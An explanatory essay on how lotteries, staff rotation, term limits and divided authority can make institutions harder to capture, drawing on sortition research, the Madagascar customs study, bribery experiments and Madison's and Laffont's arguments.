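Suppose a narrow interest already controls 30% of a large pool, and a lottery picks a panel of 12. The chance that the interest controls exactly k members is C(12, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(12−k), where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 12. Summing this for k = 7 to 12 gives a 3.9% chance that the interest controls a majority. For a panel of 100, the chance that it controls at least 51 members is about 1 in 110,000.

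The small panel looks weaker once blocking votes and repeated draws are considered. If six of the 12 votes can block a decision, the interest would have enough votes to block about 12% of the time. A city that drew a new 12-person panel every month would have a 38% chance of at least one captured majority in a year. However, the interest could not choose the month, and its majority would last only that month, whereas real capture persists.

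These figures also assume that captured people are no more likely to serve than anyone else. In practice, organisers usually invite a large random sample of the population and then draw the panel from those who volunteer. People with a stake in the subject have more reason to say yes. In the next table, the interest controls 30% of the population, and the rate at which its people accept varies.

| How often captured people accept, compared with others | Their share of the volunteers | Captured majority, panel of 12 | Captured majority, panel of 100 |
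|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 30% | 3.9% | 0.0009% |
| Twice as often | 46% | 29% | 19% |
| Three times as often | 56% | 56% | 88% |

A large panel usually reflects the makeup of its volunteer pool more closely than a small one. A larger panel therefore protects the public when the group seeking capture makes up a minority of the volunteers, but harms the public when that group makes up a majority.

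Organisers try to correct for refusals with quotas, such as a rule that 50 of 100 members must be women. Without quotas, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), panels would probably have too many older and highly educated people. Quotas reduce the risk of capture only if some of the groups they balance are more heavily influenced than others. Suppose half the pool lives in a factory town, where the company controls 50% of people, and half lives elsewhere, where it controls 10%. Giving each half six of the 12 seats cuts the chance that the company controls a majority from 3.9% to 2.2%. Quotas for age and sex would not help against a company with allies of every age and both sexes. Quotas for political views might work better, but *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) notes that organisers have seldom selected members by their views,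 which has left assemblies politically unbalanced.

A more ambitious correction estimates how likely each volunteer was to accept and gives a better chance of selection to the kinds of people who usually refuse. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) made such estimates from public survey data and one real panel. But surveys are unlikely to reveal who has private ties to a company.

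Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie. If a panel needs three young people from rural areas and only three volunteer, anyone else who falsely claims to be one has a good chance of a seat. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) reports that volunteers can guarantee their own selection by misreporting their traits under Leximin, a selection method that raises the lowest chances of selection as far as possible, regardless of how high the others go. A method that lowers the highest chances resists lying, but often leaves many volunteers with no chance. Baharav and Flanigan's compromise limits both extremes, and the most a volunteer can gain by lying shrinks as the pool grows.

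### Should citizens chosen by lot write laws?

Some political theorists, including Alexander Guerrero and Hélène Landemore, propose replacing elected legislators with citizens chosen by lot. Others would put a randomly chosen chamber beside an elected one. Bagg supports sortition but opposes giving these citizens the job of legislating, for the following reasons:

1. Legislation has no fixed subject, and a decision in one area affects the money and priorities available in others.
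2. People new to politics would therefore need years of training to form independent opinions on it all.
3. If they served that long, they would form factions and develop careers, and so face the same temptations as elected politicians.
4. If they served briefly, they would depend on the staff who set the agenda and explain the issues.
5. Powerful interests would then go to great lengths to capture the staff, and this would probably cancel out the benefits of random selection.

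Guerrero's proposal, as Bagg describes it, addresses the second step by creating legislatures that each handle a single issue, so members have less to learn. Bagg replies that someone must still divide up the issues and set priorities among them, and that these may be the most important decisions. Another possible answer is for one randomly chosen body to set the agenda and another to decide. East Belgium has a permanent citizens' council with the power to set agendas, so organisers need not always control the agenda.

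Supporters of a mixed system can answer that parties in the elected chamber would contest the agenda in public. Bagg considers this an improvement, but expects the citizens to follow the parties. Some who favor lots over elections, including Guerrero, worry that a mixed system would lose the advantages of the lot.

Elected legislators depend on staff and lobbyists too. Bagg gives good reasons to expect attempts to capture a legislature chosen by lot, but the argument doesn't settle the empirical question of whether it would end up more captured than an elected one. Elections have the advantage that voters can remove a party that has served a narrow interest, while a panel's staff may stay on after its members go home.

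Real assemblies offer only indirect evidence. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the repeal in a 2018 referendum. In Oregon, small panels have studied ballot measures, heard from advocates and experts, and written statements to help voters decide. In both places the panel had a fairly narrow question and voters made the final decision, which fits Bagg's view that lots suit limited tasks. But these results don't show how far organisers or experts influenced the members' views.

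Organisers have opportunities to influence a panel chosen by lot. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* describes a long-running panel that began with a random draw. When members left, the project used market research methods to recruit seven replacements and fill gaps in the required mix of people. Project staff then held a one-day event to explain the topics discussed so far and the main outcomes. Five existing members also gave their own perspectives, which is a sensible precaution. There is no sign that the staff misused their position, but they chose the newcomers and gave them much of their first account of the panel's work.

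Bagg proposes citizen oversight juries instead. Each would meet for a few days or weeks to decide whether a particular official ruling had favoured a private interest at the public's expense. Lawmakers would set the standard of proof in advance, and an advocate for each side would present the evidence, so jurors would rely less on supposedly neutral staff. Service would be compulsory, which would largely solve the problem of refusals. An outside group's appeal could trigger a review, or reviews could be automatic for mergers and for defence contracts above a certain value. The jury might overturn the ruling or only refer it to judges, experts or legislators.

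This reduces control over the agenda but doesn't remove it, because someone still decides which rulings qualify and which groups may appeal. Bagg concedes that a legislature could set up the juries in a biased way, but points out that the same is true of any oversight body. The advocates may also be unequally matched. If a merger costs each of a million customers a few dollars, the company's lawyers may face a poorly funded opponent.

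Jurors would also find it hard to establish that the company caused the decision, and most accusations of capture fail on this point. Bagg suggests that for defence contracts, lawmakers could require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the contractor manipulated officials. Few cases would meet that standard. For mergers, they could require only proof of harm to the public interest, but jurors would then have to settle a broad policy dispute, the kind of work Bagg wanted to spare them. Bagg worries most that the juries would become one more veto that blocks reform.

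Bagg is probably right that a jury needs far less training than a legislature and so gives its staff less influence. The case for the juries still rests on reasoning and a comparison with courts, and Bagg claims only that they should be tried out.

### Who controls the draw?

Whoever runs a lottery may be able to rig it. In Venice a member of the oligarchy drew the lots until 1328. From then on, the job went to the first boy that a certain official saw after praying in St Mark's Basilica on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and put him where the official would see him first.

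*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) documents a modern case at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. A broker files a declaration for each import, and a customs inspector checks how much tax is due. To prevent deals between the two, official rules require a computer system to assign declarations to inspectors at random, with more going to those who work faster. The port had about 16 inspectors, and each oversaw the collection of 1.3% of the country's taxes.

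The researchers looked for inspectors who handled a broker's declarations more often than random assignment would produce. An inspector who handles 6% of all declarations in a half-year should handle about 6% of any one broker's, and a share of 20% would be hard to explain by chance. In records from January 2015 to November 2017, 4,661 of 45,058 declarations (10%) went to an inspector who handled that broker's declarations significantly more often than expected.

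These declarations had higher tax rates and more warning signs of evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and reported fraud less often. Chalendard and colleagues estimated that without the excess pairings, tax revenue would have been 26% higher on the affected declarations and 3% higher across the port. Two inspectors typically accounted for 55% of the losses in a half-year. Ordinary performance figures hid the problem because the most corrupt inspectors got the most valuable declarations and so collected more tax on each one than their colleagues.

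Chalendard and colleagues infer that brokers paid IT staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted, though they never observed a bribe. The pattern remained when they accounted for inspectors' work schedules. Customs managers acted on the evidence by sanctioning some inspectors and suspending the head of the IT department. On 18 November 2017 they handed the draw to GasyNet, an outside contractor with its own software.

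The suspicious pairings almost vanished, then returned about four months later. GasyNet's draw was still random, but customs IT staff had worked out how to switch off the automatic notification GasyNet received for each new declaration. They kept 1,275 of 17,736 declarations (7.2%) out of the draw this way. GasyNet caught this by comparing its daily list with the list of declarations that had cleared customs.

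Some of the withheld declarations were probably innocent, because switching off the messages affected everything that brokers filed at that moment. But 36% of them showed excess pairing, and they tended to go to inspectors whom the same brokers had favoured before. Declarations that went through GasyNet's draw showed almost no excess pairing. This contrast is better evidence that the random draw worked than the initial fall, which came after managers had also punished staff. After the reform, the IT staff no longer ran the draw but still controlled which declarations went into it.

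### Draws that anyone can check

An organisation can also run a lottery whose result any outsider can recalculate. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a nominating committee that picks people for its leadership posts. Each year it draws the committee's ten voting members from a pool of volunteers. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, describes how this works:

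1. The organiser publishes a numbered list of eligible volunteers and allows time for objections.
2. The organiser publishes the exact formula and names the future events, such as government lotteries, that will supply the random numbers.
3. After those events, a program joins the winning numbers into one string and applies a hash function, which turns any text into a large, unpredictable number.
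4. The program divides that number by the number of volunteers, and the remainder plus one gives the position on the list of the first person chosen.
5. It repeats the calculation with a new hash and a list one name shorter until it has filled every seat.

For example, with 168 volunteers and a hash value of 1,000, the remainder is 160, so volunteer 161 gets the seat. Real hash values have up to 39 digits. Anyone with the list and the lottery results can repeat the calculation.

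The final source of randomness must be hard to influence, because someone who already knew the other numbers could work out which result they needed. The organiser also cannot safely add or delete a name after publication, since changing the length of the list can change every selection. Instead, the program skips anyone who turns out to be ineligible. After comments from members, the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) moved all the lotteries to dates after the deadline for challenging the list, so that nobody would know the numbers while the list was still open to dispute.

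Publishing the pool works well when people want to be in it, because anyone left out has a reason to complain. But the brokers at Toamasina who had made deals wanted their declarations left out, so a public list would have exposed them only if someone else had checked it against a complete record of imports, as GasyNet did.

A verifiable draw can still be made from a lopsided pool. In July 2026 the IETF drew from 168 volunteers, and five of the first 13 people selected worked for Huawei, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 9/10 Volunteers* (2026). A rule allows only two members with the same affiliation, so the chair passed over the other three. Without that rule, Huawei staff would have held four of the ten seats after an honest draw.

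Lotteries for citizens' assemblies are harder to verify because the panels must meet quotas. Baharav and Flanigan describe one solution, in which organisers publish a list of acceptable panels, usually 1,000, with the names disguised, and then draw one in public. A volunteer who appears on 50 of the 1,000 panels can see that their chance is 5%. But the organisers' software still decides which panels go on the list, and de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) found in *Maximally Random Sortition* that the algorithms in common use choose among only a few of the possible panels. Their own algorithm gives every panel that meets the quotas an equal chance. This leaves the organisers no discretion once they have set the quotas and recruited the pool, and makes bribery harder because the result is as hard as possible to predict. The algorithm worked on 78 of the 86 real selection problems they tried, and failed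 on those with unusually many quotas.

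## Does rotation break corrupt relationships or strengthen those who stay?

A lottery stops a buyer from knowing who will decide, but only until the draw. If the people selected then stay for years, the buyer has time to get to know them. Rotation limits that time by replacing or reassigning people at set intervals or at random.

The case for rotation starts from the fact that no court will enforce a bribe. An importer who pays a customs inspector to overlook a shipment can't sue if the inspector keeps the money and charges the full duty anyway. The inspector has a selfish reason to keep the bargain only if more bribes will follow. Game theorists call this kind of ongoing exchange a repeated game.

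Suppose an official would need 6 to make up for the effort and excuses to superiors that a favour takes, and the favour is worth 18 to a firm. The firm pays a bribe b before each favour, but stops paying permanently if the official ever takes the bribe without delivering. After each dealing, the two deal again with probability q. An official who cheats gets b once. An official who always delivers gains b − 6 each time, for an expected total of (b − 6)/(1 − q). Delivering is the better choice only if b is at least 6/q.

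If q is 0.9, a bribe of 6.67 is enough, but if q is 0.5, the firm must pay 12. Rotation is meant to push q below a third, where no bribe works because the official would need more than the favour is worth to the firm.

The main forms of rotation disrupt relationships differently. Reassignment moves an employee to another office, shift or set of cases, and the employee still has a career to lose. A term limit ends the job, which breaks the relationship but also removes a reward for doing the job well. Staggered terms replace a body's members a few at a time. On a nine-member board with nine-year terms and one vacancy a year, a president who serves four years can normally appoint only four members, one short of a majority. Staggering also keeps experienced members in place, though they may introduce newcomers to old corrupt arrangements.

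### Bribery in the laboratory

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of federal staff in posts prone to corruption. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested rotation in an experiment with students in Bonn. In each of 30 rounds, a student playing a firm could offer 1 to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, to a student playing an official. The official accepted or refused the offer, then chose between two options. One gave each player 36 talers. The other gave the firm 56 and the official 30, but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other participants, who together lost more than the pair gained. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would be disqualified and lose everything they had earned. The instructions did not mention bribery.

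In three new sessions, the computer paired firms and officials at random each round. Abbink compared these sessions with an earlier experiment in which 18 pairs had stayed together throughout.

| | Fixed pairs | New pairs each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds in which the official chose the harmful option | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Firms offered less, and officials who received an offer were less likely to return the favour. But firms still offered something in about a third of rounds, even though a purely selfish official would have kept the money without returning the favour. Abbink had pointed out that people often reciprocate with strangers, and that bribes have influenced the choice of Olympic host cities even though the city and those who voted on the bids expected no further dealings.

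The experiment is closer to assigning each case at random than to most real staff rotation. Five years is the most common rotation interval among border agencies in the European Union, and in that time a firm could deal with the same official hundreds of times.

Later experiments found that rotation affected officials more reliably than bribers. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Bühren (2020) found that participants playing officials in both countries more often kept a bribe without returning the favour when they faced strangers. German participants playing firms responded with fewer and smaller bribes. The change in bribes was not statistically significant among Chinese participants, which Bühren suggests may be due to different norms of trust and reciprocity.

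Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2021), in *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014) modified Abbink's game and found the opposite, with less bribery when pairs stayed together. The number of rounds between rotations made no difference. The laboratory evidence favours rotation, but the results depend on the experiment's design, and an office that rotates its staff should still expect bribe offers.

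### What happens in real offices

There is less evidence from real offices. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review of the customs sector by an anti-corruption research centre, cites a 2017 literature search that found no field studies of rotation. Moldova's customs service moved 168 people in the second half of 2002. It reported that one office, after 80% of its staff had moved, collected more revenue in a week than in the previous month. But the service was judging its own policy, and staff who had just seen most of their colleagues move may have behaved well only temporarily.

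Rotation can also expose old misconduct. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that US forest rangers could hide malpractice from their superiors but not from their successors, who had good reason to report it before they were blamed for it themselves. Zeng (2017), in *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement*, looked for a similar effect in Chinese provinces between 1998 and 2013 and found that those with more leaders from elsewhere did not pursue corruption noticeably harder. Enforcement rose and fell with campaigns ordered from Beijing, so local leaders may have had little freedom to act on what they found.

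Rotation achieves little if the replacements belong to the same network. U4 reports that corrupt customs networks in Serbia in the 1990s quickly adapted to new border crossings. In Shenzhen, China, several rounds of rotation failed to stop bribery in a customs division that had copied its methods from other divisions. Rotating AI models could fail similarly if one supplier controlled them all.

Rotation can help people who stay, such as customs brokers. In a model by the economist Bayar, clients stop building ties with officials because each official soon leaves. A broker builds those ties instead and sells access to many clients, which lowers the cost of each corrupt deal, so corruption can increase. Bayar's remedy is to move officials so often that brokers can't recover what they spend on building ties. But frequent moves leave officials less time to learn the job.

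### Who controls the postings?

Under rotation, someone has to decide who moves where, and other people will pay to influence that decision. In Benin, customs officials bribed their way into lucrative posts and then took more bribes, partly to recover the cost. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold criminal groups a secret schedule of which officials would be rotated where.

Superiors can also use transfers as a threat. In *FDI Liberalization Increases Local Corruption*, Helms, Pandya and Sekhri studied Indian districts after the country opened further to foreign investment in 2005. In districts exposed to the new investment, officials with limited career prospects became more likely to move and to get posts with many opportunities for corruption. Politicians' personal assets grew 24% more than normal, but only where the politicians could influence transfers. Helms and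 colleagues argue that politicians use this influence to pressure officials to help with corruption.

Rotation can also remove honest staff. U4 cites a warning that corrupt superiors may use it to punish subordinates who resist them. In a study of the Turkish national police, most respondents said that superiors often applied the rotation policy unfairly. One respondent admitted getting a false medical report to escape what looked like a politically motivated demotion. Romania abolished mandatory rotation for sensitive public posts in 2016, partly because people associated it with punishment under communism.

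A fixed rule about when people move makes it harder to single out an honest inspector for transfer. If a random draw shortly before the move decides where each person goes, nobody can sell the list of postings in advance. Whoever runs the draw could still be corrupted, but outsiders can check a draw more easily than a manager's reasons for a transfer.

### Do term limits remove a reason to behave?

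Brazil limits mayors to two consecutive terms. In 2003, its federal government began using a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audits to compare first-term mayors, who still had re-election at stake, with second-term mayors, who could not run again. The share of federal money lost to corruption was 27% lower under first-term mayors, a difference of about $55,000 per municipality.

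Second-term mayors might differ from first-term mayors in other ways, such as political skill. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared places where the incumbent had barely won re-election with places where the incumbent had barely lost, and again found less corruption under first-term mayors. The difference was small where there were local media or a local public prosecutor.

Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, extended the test to audits from 2003 to 2015, using a language model to read 2,197 reports. First-term mayors again looked less corrupt, but the difference was smaller and statistically significant on only one of three measures. In close elections it was indistinguishable from zero. The difference was clear in 2003–2004, close to zero from 2005 to 2012, and large again from 2013 to 2015.

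Part of the explanation is probably that mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution than those elected in 2000 or 2012. A mayor who fears prosecution has a reason to stay honest even in a final term. The 27% figure therefore describes Brazil in the early 2000s and is a poor guide to what a term limit would do elsewhere.

Time in office can do harm even when a mayor can run again. Coviello and Gagliarducci (2016), in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, studied 28,058 Italian public works auctions. Italy introduced a two-term limit for mayors in 1993 but did not count terms already served, so mayors with different lengths of service could face the same electoral future. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of time served from the effect of being unable to run again.

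One more term for a mayor reduced the number of bidders by 11% and increased repeat awards to the same firm by 26%. It added about €3,400 to the cost of an average €540,000 contract, less than 1%. Experienced mayors' projects also had longer delays, which makes it less likely that they were paying more for better work. Coviello and Gagliarducci take these results as a sign that mayors and contractors gradually learn to collude, though the study did not observe collusion directly.

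A mayor's last term carries two risks, because the mayor has had time to form ties with contractors and no longer needs votes. Limiting every mayor to one term would reduce the first risk, but then no mayor would need votes while in office. Research on Mexican firms, cited by Coviello and Gagliarducci, found that corruption was worse when politicians expected to stay in office for either a short or a long time than when they expected something in between.

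Elections can also break up networks, without requiring officials to leave by a fixed date. *It Takes a Village Election* (Bazzi, Hilmy and colleagues, 2026) compared Indonesian villages where the incumbent head had narrowly lost with villages where the incumbent had narrowly won. New heads employed fewer relatives, and their staff had more contact with residents. Public services improved by about half a standard deviation, but only where the head had no relatives in the village government. The gains were larger where more time had passed since the election, perhaps because changing staff is disruptive at first. Earlier research in Brazil, which the paper cites, found that turnover of municipal staff harmed schools.

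### Who gained from term limits in US states?

Twenty-one US states adopted term limits for their legislators in the early 1990s. For *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (2006), Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states. They found that term limits had almost no effect on the kinds of people elected, but gave governors and state agencies more power over legislation and reduced the influence of party leaders and committee chairs. In an earlier book, Carey, Niemi and Powell suggested, less confidently, that legislative staff might also have gained power.

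In *On the Outside Looking In*, lobbyists from five states with term limits largely agreed that influence had moved from the legislature to governors, agencies and interest groups. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report chronicles downside of term limits* (2006) explains that committee chairs under term limits have less time to learn a subject, so they rely on lobbyists for policy expertise and on staff for institutional memory. In four states that researchers studied in depth, legislators made many fewer changes to governors' budgets after the limits took effect.

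A known end date can also weaken honest relationships. A lobbyist who misleads a legislator normally risks losing access later, but that risk matters less when the legislator is about to leave. Pew reports that this has led to unethical behaviour in some cases.

But turnover hurts some lobbyists. Strickland and Crosson found that multi-client lobbying, in which one lobbyist represents several interests, is less common in states with term limits. They argue that low turnover lets lobbyists build lasting relationships with legislators, which attract clients. *The contingent value of connections* (2023) examined seven decades of former legislators who became lobbyists and found that their services were worth less where turnover was higher.

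These findings are compatible because term limits seem to hurt lobbyists who sell personal connections and help organisations that supply knowledge new legislators lack. But the surveys record what insiders believed about influence, and don't show that any group used its influence against the public.

### Which tasks suit short terms?

Short terms work best for tasks that newcomers can learn quickly and that others can check from records. They are most useful where one official can do valuable favours for identifiable clients, as in inspecting cargo or awarding standard contracts. Writing a state budget or supervising a nuclear plant takes much longer to learn. A newcomer has to rely on people who already understand the job, and those people may work for the industry being supervised.

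Rotation can also be expensive and disruptive. Namibia's police seldom applied their rotation policy because it was expensive, though respondents in one study thought it effective. In El Salvador, poor planning left some rotated customs staff without the access they needed, which delayed goods. Italy's customs agency limits these problems by setting shorter postings for riskier roles.

Where expertise is scarce, an office with several specialists can keep them in their jobs and assign their cases at random. The office then keeps what its staff have learned, and a firm can't count on getting the same specialist next time. Random assignment offers little protection when there are only one or two specialists, because the firm will soon meet the same person again.

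## When does dividing authority make capture harder?

Where an office has too few specialists for random assignment to work, the government can give part of the decision to another body. A firm that wins over the specialist then still has only part of what it needs. Institutions divide authority in three main ways:

- among more people, as when a commission of five replaces a single commissioner;
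- among functions, so that one body proposes, another decides, a third carries out the decision and a fourth judges disputes about it;
- among territories or levels of government, as when each province has its own regulator, or a province and the nation both have a say.

Adding people to a committee may make it only slightly harder to capture. Dividing functions creates several successive obstacles, because a mining company that drafts a favourable rule must still get it passed, leniently enforced and upheld in court. Dividing territory mostly limits the damage. If each of 20 provinces licenses its own mines, a company that captures one licensing office gets what it wants only in that province. A second level of government adds an obstacle only where both levels have authority over the same matter.

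### Madison on factions and departments

The best-known arguments for dividing authority come from newspaper essays James Madison wrote in support of the proposed US Constitution. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), he worried most about a majority faction, since the majority could outvote a smaller one. His remedy was a large republic. With more interests in the country, a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing anyone. If it does, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together. People with dishonest plans also distrust one another, and this slows them down more when a plan needs more people.

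This argument fits oppression by a majority better than it fits most capture. Madison thought that a minority faction might "clog the administration" but could not "execute and mask its violence under the forms of the Constitution". But a captured regulator lets a handful of firms do much the same, by serving their interests through lawful procedures. The obstacles that hamper an oppressive majority also hamper a majority trying to defend itself. Ten million electricity customers, for example, will find it harder to organise than four power companies.

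Madison argued in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that each department of government should have the means to resist the others, and that its officials should have personal motives for doing so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." An official who defends the powers of the office out of vanity still protects the public. The members of one department should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not control their pay. Madison allowed an exception to the rule on appointments for judges, because they need special qualifications and their permanent tenure would soon end any sense that they depended on whoever appointed them.

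Madison also described a "double security", in which Americans first divide power between the state and national governments, and each government then divides its share among departments. The two governments check each other, and each checks itself. But one level can sometimes remove the other's check, as federal banking agencies did when they exempted the lenders they supervised from state mortgage laws.

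Madison wanted the two chambers of the legislature to differ in how their members were elected. In *Towards a theory of bicameralism*, Grofman, Brunell and Feld (2011) explain why this matters with an argument from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. A group that trades votes, supporting other people's causes in return for help with its own, can control one chamber with just over half the voters in just over half the districts, or about a quarter of all voters. A second chamber with identical districts adds no protection, because the same quarter controls both. If each district for one chamber instead contains an even mix of voters from the other chamber's districts, the expected share rises to 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16, or about 44%, where the last term avoids counting the overlap twice. A quarter could still be enough in principle, but Buchanan and Tullock expected the voters who mattered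 in both chambers to demand too much in return for their support.

### Ostrom's nested organisations

In 1990 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom proposed eight principles that seemed to explain how some communities had successfully managed shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for a long time. The eighth concerns resources that belong to a larger system. According to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, communities organise the use, upkeep and policing of such resources in "multiple layers of nested enterprises". For example, farmers on one canal might set their own watering turns while a federation covering all the canals manages the river. The farmers can see who takes too much, and the federation can step in if one family dominates a canal.

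Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles on 77 cases. For each principle, they compared whether it was present with whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. Nesting had the weakest statistical support. It was the only principle whose link with success was not significant at the 5% level, though it was at 10%. These results are only indirect evidence about capture, because success meant good long-term management of the resource, and a powerful family could capture a fishery and still keep it well stocked.

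### Splitting one regulator into two

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows how two regulators can be harder to capture than one, even if both are corruptible. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) presents a similar model that Laffont developed with Mathieu Meleu.

In that model, a government buys a service from a monopoly, such as a water company, without knowing whether the company's costs are high or low. A low-cost company can pretend that its costs are high and keep the difference, say 100. A regulator who finds proof of the low costs can report it or take a bribe of up to 100 from the company to hide it. The government therefore has to offer a reward for reporting that matches the bribe.

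Suppose costs are low, and two separate tests each have a 50% chance of proving it. One regulator could run both tests, or two regulators could run one each.

| Tests that find proof | Probability | Reward with one regulator | Total reward with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 100 | 0 |
| Only one | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 75 | 50 |

When both regulators have proof, the company gains nothing by paying one to stay silent if the other reports. The government can therefore pay 100 to a regulator who reports alone and nothing when both report. A regulator who finds proof doesn't know whether the other has found any. Reporting earns 100 half the time, when the other regulator has found nothing. Offering to hide the proof earns the same, because the company pays only in that case. A slightly higher reward makes reporting the better choice.

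Splitting the regulator saves the government money only if both regulators can discover the same fact. Each regulator's silence is then worth less, because the other might report the fact. Giving each regulator part of the information is therefore not enough. Splitting would save nothing if the two regulators' tests never succeeded together. If the tests always agreed, the government would not need to pay a reward, because neither regulator could sell its silence.

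The split fails if the two regulators collude, because they can then act as one, and the average reward returns to 75. Sharing their findings before approaching the company is enough, because it lets them coordinate their demands. Laffont calls the assumption that separate regulators won't collude the major weakness of this kind of argument, and warns that officials who supervise each other can easily trade favours. This is a problem for Madison's plan to have departments check one another, because officials will do so only while they gain more from rivalry than from a truce.

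A second regulator also costs money every year, whether or not there is anything to find, and specialised regulators may be easier to bribe. Laffont concluded that developing countries would in many ways benefit more from separate regulators, but would also have more trouble keeping them from colluding.

Separate bodies can also examine the same conduct at different times. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) models a company that might neglect safety and is inspected before an accident and investigated afterwards. If one agency does both jobs, the company can spread its bribes over both occasions, and several small payments are easier to make than one large one. If different agencies do them, an inspector who takes a bribe has to worry that the investigator will uncover both the negligence and the bribe.

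Canada divided authority this way in aviation. Its Department of Transport used to set safety standards, license airlines, operate airports and air traffic control, and investigate crashes, so it could end up investigating its own mistakes. After concern grew about the department's independence from the industry, the government gave accident investigation to a new Canadian Aviation Safety Board.

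Dividing authority can also multiply bribes. Hiriart and colleagues discuss a model by the economists Shleifer and Vishny in which each official sets a bribe without regard to what the others charge, resulting in excessive bribery. They object that the model ignores how a government might respond, but concede that it may be convincing where institutions are weak. The effect depends largely on which power the government divides. Letting several officials each refuse a permit allows every one of them to demand a bribe, while letting several each expose wrongdoing makes any one official's silence worth less.

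### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose a company must capture three bodies to get its way and has a 10% chance of capturing each. If those chances are independent, its chance of capturing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

Now suppose that half of each body's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a president who appoints the members of all three. There is a 5% chance that the company wins over the president and so captures all three bodies at once. Otherwise, it has a separate chance of about 5.3% of capturing each body, which keeps the total risk to each at 10%. The chance that it captures all three is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5%. That is about fifty times the earlier figure, even though the risk to each body is unchanged.

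| Number of bodies | All captured, independent risks | All captured, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

When a single cause can capture every body at once, increasing the number of bodies from three to five does almost nothing to reduce the risk of losing them all. Halving the shared risk, for instance by giving the president less control over appointments, would cut the chance of losing all three to about 2.5%, even if each body's total risk stayed at 10%.

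The calculation treats capture as a chance event, but a company can choose its targets. If it learns that one person appoints all three bodies, it will concentrate its efforts on that person, and the shared risk may rise well above 5%.

### How to look for shared causes

Madison's essay supplies two tests for shared causes, appointment and pay. Information, staff and suppliers need checking too. The simplest method is to write down who provides each of these to each body and look for names that recur. Here is an imaginary city in which three bodies oversee property development:

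| | Planning board | Ethics panel | Appeals tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | Mayor | Mayor | State governor |
| Who sets the budget? | City council | City council | State legislature |
| Where do the facts come from? | Developer's traffic study | Residents' complaints | Planning board's file |
| Who employs the staff? | Planning department | City attorney | The tribunal |
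| Who supplies the software? | Firm A | Firm B | Firm A |

A developer who wins over the mayor could influence both the planning board and the ethics panel. The state appoints and funds the appeals tribunal, but the tribunal relies on the planning board's file, which contains the developer's traffic study. A misleading study could therefore affect both the original decision and the appeal. The tribunal could avoid this by commissioning its own study.

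Overlap helps in Laffont's model because two regulators who can each discover the same fact check each other. If they instead read the same report, its author can mislead them both.

What staff can do in practice can matter more than how duties are officially divided. At Madagascar's main port, an outside contractor ran the random draw, but customs IT staff could still decide which declarations reached it. A supplier shared by two bodies matters most when its product affects their decisions. If it provides only email, the risk is mainly to confidentiality, but if its software ranks or summarises cases, one fault could bias both bodies. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes applying separated powers and federalism to the governance of AI. Those checks would be weaker if the bodies all relied on one company's model.

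### Dividing lawmaking among bodies chosen by lot

Bagg objected that a legislature chosen by lot would depend on the staff who set its agenda and explain the issues. Bouricius (2013), in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, proposes dividing the legislature's work so that no single group of citizens or staff controls a law from start to finish. The precedent is Athens after 403 BC, where a council of 500 chosen by lot prepared the agenda, an open assembly could call for a new law, and a separate panel of 1,001 citizens chosen by lot had to approve it.

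| Body | Task | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda Council | Chooses topics | Volunteers chosen by lot |
| Interest Panels | Draft proposals | About 12 volunteers each, with no limit on the number of panels |
| Review Panels | Hold hearings and turn the drafts into a final bill | About 150 volunteers chosen by lot, serving perhaps three years |
| Policy Juries | Vote on one bill | At least 400 people chosen by lot, with service normally compulsory |
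| Rules Council | Sets procedures for all the bodies | Chosen by lot, for limited terms |
| Oversight Council | Monitors staff and rules on complaints of bias | Chosen by lot |

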